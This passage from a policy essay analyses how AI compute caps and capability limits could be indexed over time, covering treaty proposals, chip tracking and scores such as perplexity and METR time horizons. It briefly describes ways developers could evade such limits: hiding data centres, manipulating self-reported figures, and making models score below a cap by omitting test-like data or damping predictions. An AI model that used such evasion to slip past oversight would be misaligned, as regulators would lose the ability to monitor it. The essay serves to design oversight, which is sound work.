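|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 29% too low | 30% too low | Must cut 29% | 1% to spare |
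| India | 4% too high | 21% too low | 4% to spare | 32% to spare |
| Russia | 10% too low | 42% too low | Must cut 10% | 55% to spare |

Indexing would have spared China an unplanned emissions cut of more than two billion tonnes. But it would also have let Russia emit a billion tonnes more than it did, making Russia's promise worthless.

Marschinski and Edenhofer prefer a fixed cap with banking, which lets a country save unused allowances for a later year or borrow from future ones. In their two-period model, banking always reduces the overall fluctuation in the cuts a country must make, whatever the correlation with GDP. Banking works less well for compute, because a developer could save several years' allowance for one enormous training run, which a cap is supposed to prevent.

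Environmentalists object that an intensity limit loosens when the economy booms. Sue Wing and colleagues reply that it also tightens in a slump. This is a fair answer if an extra tonne does the same harm in a boom as in a slump. Newell and Pizer add that the case for a fixed limit is stronger if stricter control is worth more in years when the index is high. A frontier-relative compute limit could easily have this problem, since it loosens fastest when the largest training runs are growing fastest, and those may be the years when a firm limit matters most.

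### Why the kind of shock matters

Economists studying wages made a case for partial indexing in the 1970s. Jo Anna Gray (1976) and Stanley Fischer (1977) analysed contracts in which workers and firms agree a wage in advance and firms later decide how many people to employ.

Suppose the central bank creates more money and all prices rise by 10%. This is a monetary shock, which leaves productivity unchanged. If wages are fully indexed, they also rise by 10% and employment stays the same. If wages are fixed, labour becomes cheaper in real terms and firms hire too many people. Now suppose prices rise because a harvest fails. This is a real shock, because the country has less to share out. Full indexing keeps real wages at their old level, which firms can no longer afford, so they lay people off.

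Fischer (1981), in *Indexing and Inflation*, gives a simple version of the model. If wages follow a fraction δ of each price surprise, the share of a real shock that reaches output is

s = 1 / (1 + γ(1 − δ))

where γ measures how strongly output responds when prices rise relative to wages. The share of a monetary shock that reaches output is 1 − s. Take γ = 1. Without indexing, half of each kind of shock gets through. With full indexing, monetary shocks have no effect on output, but real shocks hit it in full. Halfway between, a third of a monetary shock gets through and two-thirds of a real one. Gray concluded that indexing should be full if all shocks are monetary and partial if some or all are real.

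Danziger (1981), in *On Optimal Wage Indexation When Shocks Are Real*, objects that Gray's result for real shocks depends on how she modelled them. The best degree of indexing depends on how the wage that clears the labour market moves with output. In Gray's model it rises with output, but by a smaller percentage, so partial indexing is best. If it didn't move at all, full indexing would be best, and if it moved by the same percentage, no indexing would be best. Danziger shows that other assumptions can justify almost any degree of indexing, even a negative one, and says that only evidence can settle which degree is best for actual labour markets.

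The same distinction between shocks applies to safety pledges. If general inflation raises every price and the company's revenue together, full indexing preserves what the pledge buys at no real cost to the company. If researchers' pay rises because AI companies are competing for a few hundred people, full indexing to salaries preserves the pledge's protective value by funding the same number of people, but the company bears the whole extra real cost. Partial indexing splits that cost, so the pledge funds somewhat fewer people.

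### Price indices and quality

A price index is supposed to compare the price of the same thing at two dates, but a given computer is soon off the market. If this year's chip costs 50% more than last year's and is three times as fast, the price per unit of speed has fallen by half, because 1.5/3 is 0.5. Statisticians call this a quality-adjusted price. One common method of adjustment, hedonic regression, uses the prices of many products to estimate how much buyers pay for features such as speed and memory, then removes the part of a price change that better features explain.

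A quality-adjusted computer price index falls faster than the prices buyers pay, and it can fall even while their bills rise. Suppose a company promises $100 million a year for computing in safety research and ties the sum to such an index. If speed per dollar grows about 1.3-fold a year, as Barnett estimates, the index falls by around 23% a year, and after five years the annual pledge is down to $27 million. That sum still buys as much computation as in the first year, so the pledge has kept its value as the index measures it. But if an up-to-date machine costs the same as before, the researchers can buy only about a quarter as many machines.

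As with the fuel tax, the right index depends on what the pledge should preserve. A quality-adjusted index suits a promise of a fixed amount of computation. A promise to keep safety researchers working with current equipment needs an index of what current equipment costs. Quality adjustment also requires judgement, since two chips with the same peak speed can differ in memory and so in how fast they train a model. If an agreement mentions only "computer prices", it doesn't settle which index to use or how to measure quality, and the parties may discover years later that they meant different things.

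### Tests for any index

People often object that indexing is complicated. Fischer replies that a workable index doesn't have to be perfect, only better than no index. Five tests help to decide whether it is.

Surprises in an index, meaning departures from forecast, must correlate with surprises in its target. Drafters can check this by comparing the errors in old forecasts of both, though few such forecasts exist for AI, so any estimate will be rough. If an index measures the right quantity but with random errors unrelated to it, Newell and Pizer's condition implies that full indexing helps only if those errors are smaller than the surprises in the quantity itself. Estimates of yearly algorithmic progress run from 2.5-fold to 60-fold, partly because they measure different things, so an index built on them could easily fail this test. The correlation must also last. In Sue Wing and colleagues'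 data, emissions and GDP in rich countries moved together before 1975 and after 1985, but the link weakened or even reversed during the decade of high energy prices in between.

The parties bound by the commitment should not be able to move the index. If each firm's pollution limit rises with its own output, a firm can earn extra allowances by producing more. Newell and Pizer don't worry about this for national limits tied to GDP, because no single firm has much effect on GDP. There are far fewer AI developers, so each could move an index of their activity more. One test is how much the index would change if the largest bound party changed its own figures by 10%. GDP would barely change. An average of the largest training runs at four developers of similar size would change by 2.5%, and the developers would probably supply the figures themselves.

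Somebody also has to keep publishing the index, by a consistent method, for as long as the commitment lasts. A ten-year agreement tied to an AI benchmark would need to replace it several times, because benchmarks become outdated so quickly. The parties can name a successor in the agreement and specify how to join the two series, much as Consumer Reports joined two indices of highway costs. If the old index is 180 in a year when the new one is 120, they multiply later values of the new one by 1.5. This only works if both indices cover at least one common period, so the parties should choose the successor before they need it.

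Statistical agencies revise their figures, so the agreement should say which version counts. For a spending pledge, the company can use the first figure and pay any difference the following year. A cap is harder to correct, because a developer may already have trained a model under a limit that a later revision shows was too high. Punishing the developer would be unfair and would make every limit provisional. For a cap, it is better to apply revisions only to future limits and accept that some errors will stand.

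Finally, the index must be published early enough to affect decisions. Newell and Pizer point out that an adjustment is of little use if firms learn of it after making their choices, and Marschinski and Edenhofer note that a country with an intensity target knows its allowance only once the official GDP statistics are out. Delay can even make a helpful index harmful. Jadresic (1996), in *Wage Indexation and Macroeconomic Stability*, reworked the wage models to index wages to past inflation, as real contracts do, and found that this tends to destabilise output after both monetary and real shocks. Combining the index with a preset schedule reduces the error from delay. If algorithms improve fourfold a year and a cap relies only on an index that is a year late, the cap is always four times too high. If the cap also falls threefold a year on schedule, and the index corrects only for the remaining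 improvement, the cap is too high by a third.

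## What a compute cap should be indexed to

A frontier-relative compute cap rises with the largest training runs, while a capability-constant cap falls as algorithms improve. Both have serious defenders, who disagree about which direction the cap should move, so better estimates of the two trends won't settle the argument.

Both rules in the table start at 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The table assumes that the largest runs grow 4.5-fold a year and that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year.

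| Years | Frontier-relative limit | Capability-constant limit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 1 |
| 1 | 4.5 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 13.5 |
| 2 | 2.0 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^24 | about 180 |
| 3 | 9.1 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^23 | about 2,500 |
| 4 | 4.1 × 10^27 | 1.2 × 10^23 | about 33,000 |
| 5 | 1.8 × 10^28 | 4.1 × 10^22 | about 450,000 |

Sixteen H100 chips running at full speed would reach the lower of the two five-year limits in a month but would need about 37,000 years to reach the higher one. Threefold is a cautious rate for algorithmic progress. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold, the falling limit would be 10^20 FLOP after five years, and the higher limit would be about 180 million times as large.

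The AI Act doesn't make clear whether its 10^25 FLOP threshold should rise or fall. It tells the European Commission to amend the threshold in light of "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency", so that it reflects the state of the art. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but "state of the art" suggests raising it as the largest models grow. In the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler say they think the target moves with the frontier, because the Act aims at models that match or exceed the most advanced ones and names no date at which to measure "most advanced". They also suspect that the reference to hardware is a misunderstanding, since more efficient chips let more developers reach 10^25 FLOP but don't change what a model trained with that much compute can do.

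### The case for raising the limit

Heim also co-wrote a 2025 study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, led by Alexander Erben, that makes the fullest case for a rising threshold. It too is called *Training Compute Thresholds*. Erben's team wants the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for close inspection. Training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, so a threshold with that aim has to rise at about the same pace. Regulators would review the threshold every six months and set it high enough to allow for a doubling in training compute before the next review. As a first step, the team recommends raising it from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, because the lower figure catches older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

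Much of this case is about staff. Each assessment takes skilled people, and a regulator has a limited number of them. If it has to examine hundreds of models, it may examine all of them badly.

Erben and colleagues accept that smaller models will later be able to do whatever the largest can do today. But they regard lowering the threshold as a last resort, because it would then cover many old models, and regulators might need extra conditions, such as a cut-off date, to exclude them. They prefer other legal tools. Under the AI Act, for example, the Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk even if its training compute is below the threshold.

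Their case rests on the belief that training compute is growing faster than algorithmic efficiency, although they call the measurements highly uncertain. They say the threshold might have to come down if efficiency grew faster, and Epoch AI's best guess is that it already does. This damages their plan less than it might seem to, because a regulator can find the top 15 models of a given year as long as training compute ranks that year's models roughly in order of capability. An improvement that every developer adopts does not change the ranking, however large it is. The ranking fails when one developer has a much better method than the others, or gets most of its gains from post-training that uses little compute. Erben and colleagues say that a general shift to post-training of this kind would make compute thresholds useless, but they saw no sign of one when they wrote.

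A rising limit's index, the growth of the largest runs, is also easier to measure than algorithmic progress. If the largest runs grow between fourfold and fivefold a year, the correct limit after five years is uncertain by a factor of about 3. Epoch AI's 80% interval for algorithmic progress runs from twofold to fiftyfold a year, and over five years the two ends differ by a factor of about ten million.

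### How many models each rule would cover

Erben and colleagues forecast the number of models above 10^25 FLOP at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Across those dates, their intervals run from 25 to 2,007 models. A regulator would struggle to plan its hiring around such a wide range, though the upper end explains why Erben and colleagues worry about workload.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, got narrower results with a different method. They started with total AI compute and assumed it grows about 4.1-fold a year. They assigned 40% of it to training released models, falling to 30% from 2027, and divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. The number of models depends on how much of the total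 the largest run takes, which they varied between 5% and 50%. They ran the calculation a thousand times with different values.

The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals for 2028. The row of new models above 10^25 is each year's median minus the previous year's.

| Models | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total above 10^25 FLOP | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 (103–306) |
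| Total above 10^26 FLOP | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 (45–148) |
| Total above 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 2 | 10 | 27 (9–56) |
| New that year, above 10^25 FLOP | 22 | 32 | 40 | 48 |
| New that year, within a factor of ten of the largest | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 (7–35) |

The number of new models that exceed a fixed compute threshold grows every year. If the threshold is instead set relative to the largest training run, that number barely changes from year to year, because total compute and the largest run grow together.

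A fixed threshold would capture 48 new models in 2028, compared with 15, or about three times as many. The total of 165 is not comparable with 15 because it counts every model released up to the end of 2028, but it would matter to a regulator that must also keep watching old models.

The forecast also shows that a one-off increase achieves little. Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP reduces the total number of models above it at the end of 2026 to 24, about the same as the total above 10^25 two years earlier. By 2027, about 23 new models a year would pass the higher threshold, already more than the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues have in mind.

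Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within their 90% intervals. This is weak support, since they fitted the method to data from those same years and some of the intervals are wide. Their data cover only notable models, so the true numbers are probably higher, especially for thresholds far below the frontier. But some of the models they counted will never be sold in Europe, so the AI Act wouldn't apply to them.

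### What slips below a rising limit

Suppose a reporting threshold always stands at a tenth of the largest training run. Today's largest run uses F FLOP, so the threshold is F/10. After t years the threshold has risen to

(F / 10) × 4.5^t

while the compute needed to match today's best model has fallen to

F / 3^t

The two are equal when 13.5^t = 10, or after about 0.88 years. So within eleven months, a developer could match today's best model without reporting anything. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, that would take about seven months.

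This may be acceptable if regulators have examined the original model by then and found it harmless. If they found that it could help someone make a biological weapon, the rule would end oversight of that capability less than a year after its discovery. Heim and Koessler suggest that the danger might shrink as society learns to defend itself. They treat algorithmic progress as the upper limit on how fast a threshold might need to fall, because better defences could justify a slower fall, or even a rise. But they admit that raising a threshold just to save money on oversight means accepting more risk.

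A frontier-relative cap has a further problem if it binds everyone, because the cap then determines the frontier. Suppose the cap is a tenth of the previous year's largest run. If developers comply, this year's largest run is at most a tenth the size of last year's, and the cap falls at least tenfold again next year. If the cap is instead a tenth of the largest run in history, it never changes. A frontier-relative cap therefore works only while some developer outside it keeps training larger models. Otherwise, the drafters have to write in an assumed growth rate, which turns the cap into a schedule.

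Even for a reporting threshold, the single largest training run is a poor index. One developer that did an unusually large run, or exaggerated the size of its run, would raise the threshold for all its competitors. Erben and colleagues suggest that the overall trend among leading models would be more robust.

### The case for lowering the limit

A compute cap meant to keep a capability out of reach should not rise. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) states that the threshold has to come down over time to keep covering dangerous capabilities.

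This doesn't settle where the cap should start. MIRI would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs from 10^22 FLOP. It doesn't claim to have calculated these numbers, because nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would need. Scaling laws don't help much, because they predict a model's error, and someone would still have to work out what that error means for its ability to do, say, AI research. They also assume that algorithms and data stay the same, but both are currently changing.

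MIRI responds to this uncertainty by putting the ban well below the frontier. Its staff think that current models aren't yet dangerous in the way that worries them, but may be close, since some AI companies say they can't rule out that their models would give a novice real help with biological weapons. They compare the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where it is sensible to brake.

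The lower limit has a more practical basis. At 10^22 FLOP, it is high enough that hobbyists and ordinary computer users won't break the rules by accident. Between the two limits, developers could use only methods on an approved list, mostly ones that existed before the treaty. MIRI is thus betting that 10^24 FLOP isn't enough for superintelligence with the approved methods, and that 10^22 isn't enough even with new methods developed in secret. The hundredfold gap between the limits is the margin for that secret research. If methods improve by a factor of 3 a year, the gap would cover about four years of normal progress. At a factor of 16, it would cover less than two.

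The treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) doesn't include a formula for lowering either limit. Scher and colleagues prefer to restrict the research that would make lowering necessary. If the compute needed for a capability falls by two-thirds every year, so does the size of the smallest group of chips that inspectors have to watch. The treaty starts with groups of more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. At that rate, inspectors would have to watch single chips after two and a half years, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

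They also worry about sudden gains in algorithmic efficiency. By one estimate they cite, the invention of the Transformer cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of average progress. A limit that falls by one third or even two thirds each year would be far too high the day after such a discovery, possibly without warning. An index could reflect the gain only after someone had trained a model with the new method and published the results.

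### What a falling limit costs to enforce

A lower limit covers more developers, including smaller ones. In Kumar and Manning's data for 2023, four models had used more than 10^25 FLOP, 19 had used more than 10^24 and 54 more than 10^23. A limit that falls threefold a year drops from 10^25 to 10^23 FLOP in about four years, while the number of models at each level grows.

Hidden computers are a harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how small a data centre can be before outsiders can no longer find it.

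| Size in H100 chips | Power | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling plant, unusual for a building of that size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Possibly a 12-metre container, with no distinctive cooling |

In one test, a computer program searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed every smaller one. This is a single study, and intelligence agencies may do better, but someone deliberately hiding a data centre might conceal 10,000 chips or more. Including smaller data centres also greatly increases the number of sites to check. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

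MIRI's ban starts at a level of compute too low for satellites to help. A hundred H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about four months at full speed, and they fit in that container. Its treaty therefore depends on tracking the chips themselves. Koopmanschap and Barten are more hopeful about tracking because very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored building, and this would still work as the limit fell. Existing chips are the weak point. The owners of 15.7 million of the 20.2 million known AI chips are traceable, and most of the rest probably are too, but perhaps a million chips would remain unaccounted for.

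A compute cap that falls over time can preserve protection as long as its enforcers can find the computers it covers. Once they can't, lowering it further would mainly restrict people who were willing to comply anyway.

### Adjusting the count instead of the limit

A regulator could also keep the limit fixed and change how it counts compute. Under one proposal for reporting rules, a developer with better algorithms would have to start reporting at a lower amount of compute. For example, if the threshold were 10^26 FLOP for standard methods, a company with methods four times as efficient would count each FLOP as four, so it would have to report training runs of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP or more.

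In principle, this is more precise than a yearly reduction because it would catch a jump by one developer without lowering the threshold for everyone else.

Effective compute is the training compute that a model would have needed with some earlier set of methods. Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use it yet. Its value depends on the measure of performance chosen, and researchers haven't agreed on one. Nobody can measure it until the model exists, whereas a developer knows its planned FLOP in advance. Checking it may also require access to a company's trade secrets. Heim and Koessler think it is useful inside companies, which have the necessary data. For regulators, it would fail one of the tests in the previous section, because the developer bound by the cap would supply the key number.

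A simpler counting rule could still remove part of the drift. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, the technical notes to an essay by Anthony Aguirre, would count the compute used to train the teacher as part of a distilled model's total. DistilBERT took about 3% of its teacher's training compute, but under this rule it would count as 103%. Developers could no longer get under a cap by distilling a model that was over it, though they could still copy its ideas. Inspectors would need to know where a model's training data came from, which is hard to check, but nobody would need to estimate a rate of progress.

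### Limits in the treaty proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten also compared eight proposals for international agreements. Four leave the limits open and focus on verification. The other four, all from 2025, are MIRI's treaty, Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues.

| Proposal | Training banned above | Licence or monitoring above | Speed banned above | Speed regulated above |
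|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | none | 16 H100s, about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none | none | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second | 10^17 FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second | 10^18 FLOP per second |

The bans differ by a factor of a thousand, equivalent to more than six years of algorithmic progress at a factor of 3 a year. By April 2025, two publicly available models had used more than 10^26 FLOP. A ban at 10^27 would have left room for further growth, while MIRI's would have limited new models to far less compute than those two had already used.

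These numbers are starting points, and how they change matters at least as much. Keep the Future Human proposes what is in effect a capability-constant limit, which an international agency could lower if better algorithms made that necessary. The agency could also raise the limit if developers can guarantee safety, perhaps by mathematical proof.

### Finding new risks or blocking known ones

The choice of index depends on why a regulator wants to know about a model or stop it. A regulator looking for new risks learns most from the first model with a new ability and very little from the tenth, so it can let the threshold rise and assign its staff to the next unfamiliar model. A regulator trying to keep an ability away from criminals can't let the threshold rise, because the tenth model with that ability is just as bad as the first, and perhaps worse if its developer is careless.

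Erben and colleagues list this choice among the open questions for the EU. They ask whether the aim is to anticipate future developments or to cover every model at a certain level of capability, which they note would mean lowering the threshold. Their recommendation assumes the first aim. That assumption fits the AI Act, which defines its target by comparison with the most advanced models.

MIRI faces a similar choice between aims. It mainly wants to prevent superintelligence, which presumably needs more capability than any current model has, so it could accept some progress if it knew how much was safe. Someone who mainly feared job losses might want no progress at all, since even a slightly better model could replace more workers. Both would use a limit that holds capability constant, but they would choose different capabilities to hold.

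### Using two limits

A law can pursue both aims by setting two compute limits with different requirements. The upper limit would trigger full testing and would track the size of the largest training runs, so that the number of models to test stays near 15 a year. The lower limit would apply only after those tests had found a dangerous capability in a model. It would start at the amount of compute used to train that model and fall as algorithms improved. Models above it would face lighter requirements, such as registration and a specific safeguard.

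Suppose both limits start at 10^26 FLOP, and after two years the upper limit has risen to 2 × 10^27 and the lower has fallen to 1.1 × 10^25. A developer who now matches the dangerous model with an eighth of the compute no longer has to undergo full testing, but does have to register and install the safeguard. The upper limit is already about 180 times the lower one, and more models will fall between them every year, so the lower duty must place little burden on the regulator as well as on developers. It should also end if defences against that capability improve enough, at which point the regulator can drop the lower limit.

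If a treaty bans compute above one limit and monitors it above a lower one, both limits should use the same index. If the ban started at 10^27 FLOP and fell by a factor of three each year, while the monitoring threshold started at 10^25 and rose by a factor of 4.5, monitoring would start only above the ban after about 21 months. It is safer to keep the monitoring threshold at a fixed fraction of the ban. Three of the four treaty proposals start with a ratio of 100 to 1, which a treaty could preserve.

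But then both limits fall together, and the lower one soon reaches ordinary users. If MIRI's limits fell by a factor of 3 a year to match algorithmic progress, monitoring would start at about 4 × 10^19 FLOP after five years, which a single H100 can perform overnight. Drafters who want to spare hobbyists would have to either stop lowering the monitoring limit long before that, accepting a narrower gap between it and the ban, or slow the algorithmic research that pushes both limits down.

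## Limits set by capability scores or waiting periods

A compute cap that falls every year needs an estimate of algorithmic progress, and the published estimates are far apart. Legislators could avoid that estimate by limiting capability itself. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* relates a model's capability S to its training compute F by S = k × ln(F) + b, where b rises as algorithms and data improve. If a law sets the highest permitted score at S_max, the most compute a developer can use is

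F = e^((S_max − b)/k)

When better algorithms raise b, the permitted compute falls just enough to keep the same capability out of reach, and nobody has to measure b.

Early versions of this idea named particular dangers. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes promises of the form "if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place", with a delay if the safeguards aren't ready. X might be the ability to guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the model law Anthropic proposed in June 2026 would start with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, review it at least yearly and eventually replace it with capability thresholds, because the compute needed for a dangerous model will probably fall. A general capability score is cruder than a list of dangers,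 but it might also catch dangers that nobody has thought to list.

### Perplexity

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity measures how well those predictions fit a text that the model wasn't trained on. Suppose the text has four tokens, and the model gave the tokens that actually came next probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. Their product is 0.01. The perplexity is the fourth root of 1/0.01, or about 3.16, so the predictions were on average about as uncertain as a choice among three equally likely tokens. Researchers usually quote the natural logarithm, here 1.15, and call it log-perplexity. Lower is better for both measures. Log-perplexity is the same kind of error that scaling laws predict.

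On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit of this kind in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers would agree not to pass a certain point, measured by perplexity and other tests, until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Eight days later OpenAI called in a statement for "evolving limits" on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards, and for the first threshold the main question would be whether people can still monitor the model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a developer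 that broke it.

Perplexity also doesn't measure how a model compares with people. If the limits are to be relative to human intelligence, the "other evaluations" in OpenAI's plan will have to measure that.

OpenAI has published scores for its base models (models after pre-training only) since GPT-3.5. The test text is a fixed sample of the company's internal code. Microsoft then tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same text, with OpenAI's permission. The table converts the scores to perplexity, assuming natural logarithms.

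| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI links to this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| MAI-2 Base (Microsoft) | 0.819 | 2.27 | – |
| A later OpenAI model | 0.76 | 2.14 | New results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Further abilities, not yet known |

Microsoft's score is comparable with OpenAI's because both companies also use the same tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. Different tokenisers can make scores incomparable even on identical text. If two models make the same total error of 200 on a 1,000-byte passage, but one tokeniser cuts it into 250 tokens and the other into 200, the log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0, though neither model predicted the passage better. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests reporting bits per byte,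 which converts the total error to bits and divides it by the number of bytes in the text. Both models would then score about 0.29.

Prediction scores aren't comparable if the test texts differ, because some kinds of text are easier to predict than others. A shared limit therefore needs a shared test text, and somebody has to choose it. A cap would give developers a motive to lower their scores, whereas the usual worry is that they will train on a test to raise them. A developer close to the limit could leave material resembling the test out of its training data, or reduce the confidence of the model's reported predictions, so that the model appears less capable than it is. The safest arrangement is probably for an independent body to keep several kinds of text secret, replace them often and run the test itself, with access to the model.

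Independent commentators have mostly welcomed publication but disagree about the use of the number. The blogger thezvi collected many of their reactions in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, called perplexity a natural measure for setting limits. A colleague of hers, writing in a personal capacity, doubted that it was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than compute, because much recent progress comes from using compute more efficiently. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve was an artefact of measurement. OpenAI also changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published series may not correct for that.

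A more serious problem is that GPT-5.2 scored about the same in the published series as GPT-4, which is almost three years older, as thezvi notes. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training and reasoning. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would probably have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through the whole first generation of reasoning models. Pachocki concedes that reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. A base model's score also doesn't reflect scaffolding, the software that connects models to tools and to each other, or the compute used to run them. Capability depends increasingly on both, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*.

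A given drop in perplexity also doesn't always mean the same gain. Some error is unavoidable because nobody can predict a text perfectly, and OpenAI doesn't know where this floor is. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 23% of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.50, but 55% if it is 0.65. If drafters space their thresholds evenly, each step may therefore allow a bigger jump than the one before.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

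The Epoch Capabilities Index measures finished models on many tests, so it does register gains from reasoning and post-training. Epoch AI calculates it by the method of the *Rosetta Stone* paper. Each test has a difficulty D and a steepness α, and a model of capability S should score

1 / (1 + e^(−α(S − D)))

With α = 1, a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%, and one that is two units better scores 88%. If the same model scores 88% on an old test and 50% on a new one, the new test must be two units harder. Knowing this difference puts a later model evaluated only on the new test on the same scale as models evaluated only on the old one. Epoch AI fits all the tests and models together, so the index can continue after any single test becomes too easy.

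The drawback is that old scores change when new data arrive. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in one edition of Epoch AI's tables and 142.7 in a later one. The best models gain about 14 points a year, so the difference equals only about ten days of progress. But such a revision could move a developer's model from 0.2 points under a legal limit to 0.2 points over it. As with any revised index, new editions should apply only to later models.

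A composite score can also hide a dangerous capability. A model trained heavily on biology might be dangerous in that field but mediocre in others, and its average score would look harmless. A limit meant to prevent a particular danger needs a separate test for that danger.

Public and private versions of the index showed different trends in 2026. Epoch AI scored GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, at 167 in September 2026, a gain of about 16 points a year, which is close to the earlier trend. In November, METR reported on an eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic, which calculates its own version of the index. On that version, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The two versions aren't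 directly comparable, because one follows the whole industry and the other a single company. But Anthropic's own figure was 1.7 until METR added models the company had not released, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so a regulator who sees only released models may be months behind.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration in capabilities. A compute limit tied to the largest training runs would therefore not have responded to it, while a capability limit could have. But METR also warned, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement.

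Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially valuable and might show other developers how to go faster. That may justify the secrecy, but a company's secrecy is a good reason not to put its own index into a law that binds it. A regulator would need the right to run the tests itself on unreleased models.

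### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon comes closest to measuring AI relative to people. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to a model. It fits a curve to show how the model's success rate changes with task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. A legislator would understand a limit of "eight hours" more easily than a limit of 0.76 or 167.

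A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required, though. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. The two figures differ by a factor of nearly 11, which is about fourteen months of progress if horizons double every four months. A law that set a horizon limit without specifying the success rate would therefore be almost meaningless.

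The measurements also change after publication. METR's January 2026 table, based on a revised set of tasks, listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes. In March, METR corrected its statistical method, which lowered the values of recent models by up to 20%. A full 20% cut would bring Claude Opus 4.5 to 4 hours 16 minutes. Under a five-hour limit, the unchanged model would have been legal in December, illegal in January and perhaps legal again in March.

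A bigger difficulty is that the tasks are no longer hard enough to measure the best models. METR considers measurements above about 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and in May 2026 it could say only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours. METR therefore can't reliably measure whether a model has reached a limit of one 40-hour working week, even though that limit sounds cautious. When METR judged Anthropic's pace in November, its headline figure came from the benchmark index.

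METR could write longer tasks, but people have to do them first. Suppose a reliable estimate around 160 hours needs 50 tasks, each completed by three experts. That takes 24,000 hours of skilled work, or about twelve people for a year. If horizons keep doubling every four months, the work needed for the test will double at the same rate, and human results will take longer to arrive while the models get faster. So the time horizon could support a limit near current capabilities for a while, but a ten-year agreement would need a plan from the start for replacing this measure.

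### Waiting periods

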